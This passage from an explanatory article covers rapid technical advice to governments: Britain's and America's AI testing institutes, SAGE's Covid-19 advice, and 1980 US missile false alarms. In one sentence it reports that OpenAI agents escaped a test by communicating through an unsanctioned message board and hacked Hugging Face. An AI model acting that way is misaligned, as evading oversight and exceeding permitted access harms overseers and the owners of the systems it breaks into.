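# Rapid technical advice to governments on urgent AI decisions

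## What rapid technical advice is, and which AI decisions call for it

Rapid technical advice is help that scientists, engineers and other specialists give a government that has to decide within minutes, hours or days, before the evidence is complete. Governments have long needed it for missile alarms, reactor accidents, epidemics and volcanic ash clouds. Since 2023, several have also set up public institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and brief ministers on it. Those institutes now get questions with equally short deadlines, such as whether a company should hold back a model it plans to launch next week, or whether an AI system was involved in last night's attack on a government network.

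### Advice and decision

Technical advice covers what the advisers know, how confident they are in it, and the probable effects of each option. The decision-maker still chooses between the options.

Britain has written down this division of labour for its emergency science group, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) lists what ministers are likely to need: how the emergency might develop and how likely each scenario is; the possible remedies and their pros and cons; how far the experts agree, where they differ and why; and the degree and cause of the uncertainty. Ministers then decide together in COBR, the central crisis machinery named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. SAGE "does not make decisions or set policy", according to its *About us* page.

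In late November 2026, for example, the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn about AI companies using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion aloud to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The directors gave the advice, and Burnham decided to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, and have the letter published (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

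The sentence Burnham read out is weak advice on its own, because "could" fits a 5% chance as well as an 80% chance and the sentence doesn't compare options. The Straits Times also quoted a more useful line, which concerns evidence that exists today. In it, the directors said they knew of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A minister can test that claim by asking a company for such evidence.

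Advising should be kept separate from deciding for two reasons. The first is that evidence rarely settles a decision. *Scientific Advice During Crises*, a 2018 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that decision-makers in a crisis balance science against political, diplomatic, economic and logistical considerations, so two countries with similar evidence can differ on whether to evacuate their citizens or cancel flights. The second is that experts who expect to be held legally responsible for a minister's decision have a reason to say as little as possible. The report recalls that Italy's trial of seismic experts over their advice on the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake drew attention to the question of advisers' responsibilities.

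The line is less clear in practice. SAGE may propose remedies as well as assess the ones officials bring to it, and whoever lists the options shapes the choice. Advisers can't avoid this, but they can say which options they left out and why.

### What a deadline takes away

Peer review is usually the first step that urgent advice skips. In ordinary science, other specialists check a finding before people rely on it, which takes weeks or months. The UK government asks SAGE to peer review advice only "as far as possible", and to seek outside scrutiny "where time allows". An OECD survey of governments found that crisis advice often went through no formal quality control. Officials relied instead on trusted sources, consensus, and the peer review that academic work had already passed.

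Short deadlines also leave little time to collect new data. SAGE can commission research where none exists, but a three-week study can't inform a decision due within days. The choice of experts narrows too. Staff of operational agencies such as weather services are used to giving advice at short notice, but the OECD found the wider academic community harder to reach. The problem is worse for AI because many of the people who know a new model best work for the company that built it.

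Rapid advice relies mostly on work prepared earlier. The British guidance favours advice that experts write and review before an emergency, then update as it unfolds. Where evidence is scarce, advisers extrapolate from what they know. They can also improvise checks. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one US agency put its assessment to a scientific panel that met for two days. For tropical storms, agencies in different countries run different models on the same data and compare the predicted tracks before giving advice.

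These substitutes are not equally good. A two-day panel provides a real check because it exposes a claim to people who did not make it. Trust in a source is weaker, because a good record on past questions gives a minister little evidence about tonight's answer to a new one. Comparing storm models catches mistakes in the models but not in the data they share. AI testing has a similar weakness. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes, including in the US, already use Inspect, the open-source testing software from Britain's institute. When two institutes get the same score with the same software, their agreement is a weaker check than it seems, because a flaw in the software could affect both results.

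How much survives depends on the length of the deadline.

| Time to answer | Typical case | What advisers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Missile warning | Read the sensors and follow a procedure agreed in advance |
| Hours | Reactor accident | Run prepared models on partial data, call the specialists on duty |
| Days | Epidemic, or the release of an AI model | Convene a panel, run ready-made tests, combine several estimates |
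| Weeks | A new rule | Commission short studies, consult, get outside review |

The times are rough, and they show how soon an answer is needed, not how long the event lasts. An epidemic lasts for months, but ministers may want advice about schools by the weekend. An event can also move up the table as it develops. Unusual sunspot activity may give a few days' notice of a solar storm, but the OECD estimated that 17 to 24 hours remain once forecasters detect an eruption heading for Earth.

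Unlike in the other cases, such as a solar storm, a company sets the date of a model release. A government can therefore ask the developer to wait, for example for five more days, and advisers should say what the extra days would probably reveal and what the downsides of waiting would be.

### The two institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham broke up that department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, where it now sits. AISI has over 100 technical staff, who test models, study ways to make them safer and brief officials. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety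 Institute* (2023), states that the institute is "not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions, and does not aim to declare any system safe through its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it also has no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it got its present name in 2026. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISSI makes agreements with developers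 and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, above all in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It is not a regulator either, since its agreements and the standards it helps to write are voluntary.

So neither institute can forbid a release the way a medicines agency can refuse to license a drug. Testers with no veto can report an alarming result without having to defend a ban, and a company has less reason to treat them as an opponent. However, the company may go ahead with the release despite the result.

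### Releases that nobody can take back

Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Much of their advice rests on pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure how well a model could help with an attack if it refuses, and some users will find a way around the refusals. The number of evaluations shows that such testing has become routine, but not how often a result changed a launch.

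How the developer releases a model strongly affects what a government can do with a result. Most leading American models run on the developer's own computers, and customers send requests to them over the internet. If someone discovers a danger, the developer can add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make the model work, and then run the model privately, copy it and remove its safeguards. No developer or government can recall the copies once they have spread.

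A British minister told Parliament that AISI would test models "open or closed", wherever they came from. For a foreign open-weight model, though, the test may come too late to affect the release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and the American centre assessed it afterwards. After such a release, advice can only help people defend themselves against what the model makes possible.

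Open models also limit what a government gains by restricting closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models that were 4 to 7 months older. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The comparison covers only two recent models and one kind of ability, so it may not hold generally. If it does, a minister who hears that a closed model has a dangerous new hacking skill should expect a downloadable model to have it within about half a year. Holding back the closed model gives the government time to repair defences. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island".

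### Four urgent decisions

Governments regularly have to make four kinds of decisions about AI before the evidence is available: whether to ask for a delayed or restricted release, how to respond to an incident, what to warn the public about, and how to handle a dangerous finding.

The developer decides whether to release a model. A government without a licensing law can only make requests, through ministers or, in the US, the White House. Such requests carry weight, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri show with a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British testers regained access after 17 days. A government can lift a delay at any time, and a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts, although this doesn't undo harm that users have already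 done. Open weights can't be recalled once released, which favours a short delay over hasty approval when advisers are unsure. The case for waiting weakens as the delay grows, because people who would have used the model to defend themselves go without it and rival developers continue their work.

More people share the work in an incident. Whoever runs the affected system contains the damage, and ministers decide on investigations and wider precautions. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, asked the department for an expert-led review of the lessons, and had the country's top civil servant commission a rapid check of every department's defences. Burnham's office said the attack's "speed and nature" suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The Straits Times reported this inference as "evidence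 that AI had assisted". Advisers have to expect their caveats to weaken like this as others repeat what they said.

Operators who cut off a system too early can reconnect it after some days without service, but nobody can recover records wiped in the rush to restore it. Governments may also learn of an incident late, or only from the company involved. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was still asking Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

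Ministers should also decide whether to issue public warnings, although an institute may write the text, as AISI's directors did. A government can correct a warning but can't make people forget it, and people are more likely to ignore the next warning after a false alarm. Ministers who hold back a warning can still issue it later, but that won't undo any harm people suffer in the meantime.

The last decision is who should hear about a test result, and it usually starts with the testers. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can find a way into widely used software. Somebody must choose who to tell: the developer, the makers of the software, the security services, allied governments or the public. The institute and the developer first decide together, and national security officials take over if the stakes are high. AISI's founding paper committed it to sharing results with other countries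 where this could be done ["safely, securely and appropriately"](#), which leaves the judgement to be made case by case.

Officials can publish a secret finding whenever they choose, but they can't undo publication. The people who run the vulnerable software can't fix a flaw they haven't been told about, though, so a decision to keep a finding secret needs a review date.

### Speed, rigour and independence

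Advice on decisions like these has to be fast, rigorous and independent. It is fast enough if it arrives while the options are still open. It is rigorous if its claims rest on evidence, someone other than their author has checked them, and the advisers state their uncertainty. It is independent if it would be the same whether or not it pleased the minister who asked for it or the company whose product is in question.

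The OECD's list is slightly different. It says the value of crisis advice depends on its quality, its timeliness and above all its relevance to the decision. Relevance is already part of the definition of technical advice, which has to address the options. Independence needs to be added for AI because, unlike scientists who study natural hazards such as volcanoes, testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test, which can choose who gets access.

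Each demand is easy to meet if another is neglected. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office shortened the path from a test result to the prime minister, but it also put the testers in the department that leads on AI adoption across the civil service. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. Nothing suggests that this distorted any advice. Such an arrangement is fast because the adviser already knows the test results, but it leaves the prime minister without a separate adviser whose job is to question them.

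## How Britain's SAGE brought scientists together in the pandemic

In Britain's most serious emergencies, small groups of specialists do the analysis, SAGE reviews it, and the government chief scientific adviser explains the result to ministers. This way, the people who produce an analysis are not the only ones to judge it. Britain used this system for longer during Covid-19 than in any earlier emergency. Heather Hallett chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, and her November 2025 report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, judges how well the UK's four governments obtained and used scientific advice. Hallett (2025) counted 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists who contributed.

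### From a minister's question to an answer

Suppose a new virus is spreading and ministers want to know whether closing schools would slow it. The UK government's 2024 guidance gives first responsibility to a lead department, which the government names in advance for each type of emergency. For a pandemic, it is the Department of Health and Social Care. The department should already have a response plan and a network of scientists to call, and in most emergencies that is enough.

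In the most severe or complex cases, the Prime Minister's Office can activate COBR after consulting the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Only COBR can activate SAGE, which it does when several departments need coordinated scientific advice for a joint decision. But the chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" for a risk that is growing or imminent but has not yet required COBR, so that scientists can start work before politicians recognise a crisis. Patrick Vallance, who held the post from 2018 to 2023, called one about the new coronavirus for 22 January 2020.

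The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE. In a health emergency the chief medical officer, the government's principal medical adviser, may co-chair. Staff from the Government Office for Science act as the secretariat. They find suitable experts, organise the work and keep it focused on what COBR has to decide. SAGE has no permanent members. The secretariat starts from the lead department's list, and under the guidance it should seek "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible" experts.

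The question about schools would go to several sub-groups, because no single discipline can answer it. In the pandemic, the modelling group SPI-M-O estimated how different measures would affect the epidemic, while SPI-B advised on how people would behave. At least one member of each sub-group attends the relevant SAGE meetings, reports on the sub-group's progress and takes new questions back. SAGE then reviews the work of all the groups together.

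The next step is a paper for COBR. An option paper gives the scientific pros and cons of possible measures, including those that officials have proposed. A scenario paper sets out several ways the emergency could develop, with the likelihood and impact of each. The chair approves both kinds. During Covid-19, SAGE gave its official written advice as minutes. The secretariat drafted them as an agreed statement, and the two co-chairs signed them off.

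The chief scientific adviser then explains the advice at COBR, and must be able to present the full range of SAGE's views, including those from unfamiliar fields. COBR's policy staff combine the advice with legal and logistical advice. The Treasury advises separately on the economy. If the answer depends on secret intelligence, only SAGE members with security clearance see the intelligence, and they agree with intelligence staff what they can tell the others.

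SAGE takes time to set up. Officials expect local advice groups to start before it does, partly because eminent scientists are hard to assemble quickly. When an unknown chemical, biological or radioactive substance threatens the public, the UK Health Security Agency coordinates immediate advice until SAGE is ready. SAGE's earlier emergencies, such as the volcanic ash cloud of 2010 and the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, were much shorter than the pandemic.

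### What the answer should contain

The guidance suggests describing the level of agreement among the experts on a scale from "all" to "few", and expressing uncertainty as a margin of error. It also calls for giving the reasons behind both.

The reasons experts disagree can change a minister's decision. Suppose most experts expect school closures to cut new infections by 10% to 30%, while a few expect almost no effect. If they disagree about how easily children pass on the virus, a quick study of infected households might settle the question, so a short wait could be worthwhile. If they disagree about whether families will mix more once schools shut, that study won't help, but ministers could combine the closure with limits on visits. A minister who hears only that closing schools "would probably help" can't tell which situation applies.

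### The chief advisers

The government chief scientific adviser has the rank of a department's top civil servant and reports to the cabinet secretary. Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser, who knows what the department needs and can put scientific findings to use there. Some did much more in the pandemic. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, became a co-chair of SPI-M-O in late March 2020. She briefed journalists on the models, answered officials' questions about them and arranged for two modellers to work part-time in the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce.

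Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, brought knowledge of infectious disease and clinical medicine. He also ran the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds medical studies, so he could help fill gaps in the evidence. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), Whitty recalled planning research on the virus from late January 2020. He and Vallance spoke several times a day. Both told the inquiry that they nearly always agreed, and that when they disagreed, they could explain why to ministers.

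The system relied heavily on these two people, because all contact between SAGE and the decision-makers went through them. They did not tell the scientists what was discussed inside government, which protected the scientists from political influence but left them unsure whether anyone had used their work. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

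Explaining the science to ministers was also hard. Vallance wrote in July 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had struggled with the concept of doubling times. If infections double every four days, they more than triple in a week, so a minister who doesn't understand this will underestimate the harm of waiting for another meeting.

Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, was also responsible for public health policy in the health department, and took on part of the practical response during the pandemic. He told the inquiry that this could look like trying to "wear two hats". Hallett doubted that someone in this position could advise the whole Northern Ireland government without reflecting the department's interests, and recommended making the post purely advisory.

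### January to March 2020

After the precautionary meeting on 22 January, SAGE met nine times in February, according to the official list *SAGE meetings, February 2020* (2020). The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* shows that the scientists were already very concerned about hospitals.

Officials' planning slides, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published, used a curve from SAGE's secretariat for an epidemic without countermeasures. The slides showed the epidemic peaking between mid-May and mid-June. They also covered the reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario that governments use for planning rather than as a forecast. In that scenario, demand for hospital beds would greatly exceed supply before the peak, so ministers had less time to act than the date of the peak suggested.

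On 5 March, SAGE gave modellers at Imperial College London until the next day to compare different triggers and start dates for national and regional restrictions (*SAGE 13 minutes*). The scientists were already working on when to act, but in early March they spent too little time on lockdowns, the strongest option. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the inquiry that the modelling group SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail, and that it wasn't clear to him that politicians would accept such radical measures.

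By 12 March the attempt to contain the virus had failed. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports Hallett's finding that the experts did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization, which was partly a diplomatic judgement. Advisers can mention such a concern, but ministers should weigh it, after hearing separate technical advice on whether containment still works.

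SAGE concluded on 13 March that its data were five to seven days old and that there were more cases in the country than it had thought. With infections doubling every four days, week-old figures would be less than a third of the current number. On 16 March SAGE advised adding social distancing measures as soon as possible. The government introduced advisory restrictions the same day and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* recounts.

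The inquiry cites modelling in which a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave by about 23,000. It also concluded that voluntary measures before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The second conclusion is less certain because it depends on how many people would have followed unenforced advice. Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College, told the inquiry that very few models are designed to predict such changes in behaviour.

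Part of the delay came from the advisers. Ministers chose when to act, but until mid-March the advisers had neither told them to abandon containment nor worked out in detail what a lockdown would do.

### The circuit breaker that ministers rejected

Infections were rising again by September 2020. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of measures to consider introducing immediately, including a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level. At a meeting the day before, Johnson had heard other opinions from Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, and from scientists who disagreed with the mainstream view.

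The government did not order a circuit breaker in England. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the government chose weak restrictions and that the virus continued to spread rapidly. At the end of October the government decided on a second national lockdown. Hello Rayo's *Response from all four UK governments was 'too little, too late'* reports the inquiry's finding that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or even prevented it. Wales and Northern Ireland did introduce circuit breakers, but the inquiry judged that both acted too late in the autumn, so their experience is a poor test of what an early one would have achieved.

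Ministers were entitled to reject the advice. SAGE did not assess economic costs, and ministers needed to know them. However, the economic advice covered only the effects of imposing a circuit breaker. A Treasury briefing for the chancellor called them "catastrophic" and recommended that he "push back strongly". Hallett found that the briefing did not analyse what would happen to the economy if there were no circuit breaker and infections kept rising. The Treasury's chief economic adviser, Clare Lombardelli, said the department had not thought it possible to model that alternative. Even a rough range of estimates would have let ministers compare the two options. In late October Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

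### Unclear questions and unclear aims

The questions themselves caused some of the delay. Vallance said that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Other groups got questions so vague that they had to clarify them before starting. Departments also bypassed SAGE and went directly to its sub-groups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on environmental modelling, recalled requests with "almost impossible timescales".

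Whitty thought a central desk where senior scientists and policymakers sorted requests would have helped from the start. The Covid-19 Taskforce and the Government Office for Science agreed a process for sorting and tracking requests in mid-2020. From December the head of the taskforce attended meetings of SAGE and SPI-M-O, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

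Hallett found that scientists did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. Ministers had not clearly stated their objectives or "red lines", the measures they would refuse to consider. This made the scientists cautious about which measures they modelled, as Edmunds's account of early March shows. Wales had a similar difficulty. At his first meeting, Robert Hoyle, a member of its technical advisory group, asked what the strategy was and learned that it was essentially to reduce harm. A modeller can't work out from that aim how to compare a death from the virus with a term of lost schooling.

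When ministers won't state their aims, advisers can still model the options they expect ministers to dislike and say what each possible aim would imply. Edmunds's group was free to do this, since its members often brought their own analyses to meetings without being asked.

### Who took part, and at what cost

Hallett concluded that SAGE had provided "high-quality scientific advice" under intense and sustained pressure and did not need fundamental change, but she found serious weaknesses in how the government recruited and supported the scientists. Her favourable verdict fits the system as a whole better than it fits the advice on containment in early March.

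Vallance, Whitty and the secretariat chose the first participants, looking for relevant expertise and experience of earlier epidemics such as Ebola. This was quick, but Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick scientists who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that researchers from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said there had been no time for a systematic search. Only people who could free up a lot of time could contribute much.

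Most of the outside scientists did this work unpaid, on top of their normal jobs. Some funding helped universities release staff, but Noakes said it was worth far less than the time the scientists gave. The workload also affected the advice. Noakes's group had limited capacity for thorough reviews of published research, and SPI-B lacked the resources to search and assess incoming data. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said members coped by working longer days, which may have harmed their performance.

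Many advisers also suffered abuse. Whitty needed police protection for nine months, and Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, told the inquiry about death threats against his family. Devi Sridhar, who served on Scotland's advisory group, doubted she would do so again. Such abuse may leave governments that rely on volunteers with fewer of them in the next emergency.

The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland got access to SAGE partly by chance. A Scottish public health official attended the first meeting. The secretariat invited the chief scientific adviser for Wales, who stayed away because health was outside his remit. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser for health, first attended on 11 February, as an observer who could ask questions but not join the debate. He became a full participant on 5 March. Nobody invited Northern Ireland to the first meeting. Its health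 department's chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, joined as a participant only on 29 March, after sick leave.

These gaps mattered because the devolved governments controlled their own health policy and at first had few other sources of advice. Wales initially estimated the impact of the virus by taking about 5% of the UK figures. Northern Ireland had no group of its own to interpret SAGE's papers until 27 April, more than a month after the lockdown began.

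### Did consensus hide dissent?

Critics accused SAGE of groupthink, in which members of a group come to share the same assumptions and stop questioning them. This was partly because its minutes gave a single agreed view. That practice followed a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic by Deirdre Hine, who recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that SAGE put too much emphasis on consensus. He thought that showing ministers only one opinion gave them too few options and steered them towards a particular policy.

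Several of the scientists disagreed. McLean said a consensus was not the same as a compromise. Whitty described a consensus as a central view with the spread of opinion around it, and said he and Vallance explained that spread when they briefed ministers in person. Officials who observed the meetings also heard the whole debate. Van-Tam argued that a prime minister who receives several conflicting opinions will ask which one to believe, and the decision will then rest on the view of whoever answers.

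The evidence that members failed to challenge each other is mixed. Modelling teams from several universities compared and disputed their results at SPI-M-O before SAGE saw them, and Woolhouse's complaint implies that people voiced minority views. But recruitment was narrow, and the modellers' doubts about what politicians would accept kept them from examining lockdowns earlier. Nobody can show that a more varied group would have advised differently in March.

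There is stronger evidence that disagreement among the scientists did not reach ministers. The minutes left out minority opinions, which Whitty accepted was a potential weakness. Spoken briefings helped only the people who were present or who read a good note afterwards, and Hallett was unsure whether the observers felt able to challenge the minutes. The BBC reported that when Medley was asked why the minutes did not record a high level of concern about the NHS, he replied that the civil servants responsible for them would have "completely understood" the scientists' views. Minutes that could leave out a worry held by SAGE's own scientists could easily leave out the view of a few dissenters.

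So the scientists' defence is stronger for their meetings than for their minutes. Johnson's meeting with dissenters in September 2020 did not solve the problem with the minutes, because he heard other opinions but received no written account of how and why they differed from SAGE's view.

Medley estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by two days at most. Hallett thought consensus was worth the delay, and she warned that recording every opinion would have taken much longer. Even a two-day delay matters, because infections that double every four days grow by about 40% in two. But a short note on the main minority view would add little to the delay, and advisers are already expected to report differences of opinion under the 2024 guidance. Hallett also wanted future minutes to state the group's confidence, explain what causes the uncertainty and give ministers a range of options. SAGE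 had given confidence ratings only occasionally, and Whitty said it should have given them from the beginning.

### The government's response

Hallett made five formal recommendations about scientific advice. Besides the change to McBride's post, she called for places at SAGE for the devolved governments from the start of an emergency, a register of experts with regular open calls for applications, prompt publication of advice, and standard terms for advisers that include pay and security support. The government broadly agreed with her in its March 2026 reply, the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), but made firmer commitments on some points than on others.

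The clearest change is that the devolved governments' chief scientific advisers will now be invited to observe SAGE from the outset. Their chief medical officers will be invited too in health emergencies where their governments have a role. The UK's chief scientific adviser will decide who can take part in the debate. The invitations should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Wales, though observers still can't argue for a different reading of the evidence.

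The Government Office for Science said that it already had a register of experts and would update its selection process during 2026. Open calls are the part of the recommendation most likely to reach scientists the organisers don't already know, but the Office described them only as a longer-term ambition because of the work of assessing applications. The government is also considering a smaller call for a few missing specialisms, which would avoid much of that work.

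Hallett asked for payment whenever advising takes people away from their normal jobs, and called reliance on their goodwill neither credible nor sustainable. The government then promised to review advisers' terms by 2027 and to write guidance on when it might compensate universities and companies whose staff contribute extensively. The 2024 guidance acknowledges that SAGE relies largely on goodwill. It provides for experts' personal expenses and leaves departments to consider other costs case by case.

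## Missile warning and answers agreed in advance

SAGE's members could take two days to agree on their advice, but a missile warning staff has only minutes. It copes because it always faces the same question, whether an attack is under way. The staff can therefore settle in advance which evidence counts, who joins the discussion at each stage, and what the armed forces do while the answer is uncertain. The American system of around 1980 is unusually well documented because a run of false alarms led to several investigations.

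### From a sensor report to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the system for the Senate. Satellites detected a launch first, from the infrared glow of the missile's burning motor. Radars on the ground then tracked the missile. They could detect a missile launched from a submarine near the American coast within minutes, and one launched from Soviet territory several minutes later. A missile from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine would take less.

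Four command posts watched for an attack. NORAD, the joint air defence command of the US and Canada, had its post inside a mountain in Colorado, where it analysed the data. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had its post in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis.

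A suspicious signal started a conference call among duty officers. If they couldn't dismiss it, more senior people joined.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Decide whether the signal could be a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Establish what the threat is and start protecting the forces | 4 |
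| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Respond to a threat that persists | None (nor at any earlier time) |

The first conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. The president joined only the last.

An alarm on 3 October 1979 shows how much the duty officers had to decide. A single West Coast radar indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling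 out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have connected him and the president instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data.

### Confidence in what?

NORAD's commander also stated how confident he was in each warning. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Jimmy Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that the commander's "assessed confidence" had been "no" every time. These ratings gave everyone on the call a short answer whose meaning they had learned in advance.

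But the calls included a second kind of confidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) lists "system confidence" separately from "NORAD confidence". System confidence apparently meant that the equipment was working properly. In October 1979, Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" when perhaps four or five minutes remained. A few weeks earlier, another radar had correctly reported a track with high confidence, but the object was space debris. A radar can work perfectly when there is no attack, so an adviser who reports high confidence has to say what they are confident about.

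### Why one alarm is not enough

An invented example shows why the staff wanted a second sensor. Suppose the odds of an attack in any given few minutes are 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 such periods. An alarm is therefore 99,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times (0.99 divided by 0.00001). Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this figure:

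1/10,000,000 × 99,000 = 0.0099

The sensor is excellent, but attacks are so rare that when it raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 1%.

Suppose a second sensor, equally good and with errors unrelated to the first sensor's, also gives an alarm. Multiplying by 99,000 again gives odds of about 980 to 1, or a 99.9% chance of attack. If the second sensor should have detected an attack by now but shows nothing, the chance drops to about 1 in 10,000.

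The gain disappears if one fault can set off both sensors. The table uses the same figures but varies how many of the first sensor's false alarms come from such a fault.

| False alarms due to a shared fault | Chance of attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | About 50% |
| 1 in 10 | About 9% |
| All | About 1% |

The American missile warning system relied on two kinds of sensor, radar and infrared satellites, which work on different physical principles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts how a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and reported a missile attack. A second radar of the same design could have made the same mistake, but an infrared satellite would not have, because the moon has no rocket plume. Some natural events do look like a rocket plume to a satellite, but radar then finds no missile to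 track.

Different sensors are not enough if their data pass through the same computer. After a false alarm in June 1980, Carter asked whether the two computer systems involved were connected. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that they were, although the connection had apparently not made both behave the same way.

The rule also had an exception. Richard Cammarota, an Air Force officer, wrote in *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) that no significant action followed until a second source had verified the satellites' report, unless a single source gave early and substantial evidence. The exception is understandable, since missiles from submarines could destroy radars and command posts early in an attack, but using it removes most of the protection against false alarms.

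The result also depends on the prior odds. If a crisis had raised them to 1 in 10,000, a single alarm would mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 1%. Those odds are a judgement about what the other side intends, which radar cannot supply. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that officials might have reacted more strongly to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 if relations with Moscow had been in crisis. The arithmetic supports his argument, because even a calm official should take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis.

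### November 1979: a simulated attack

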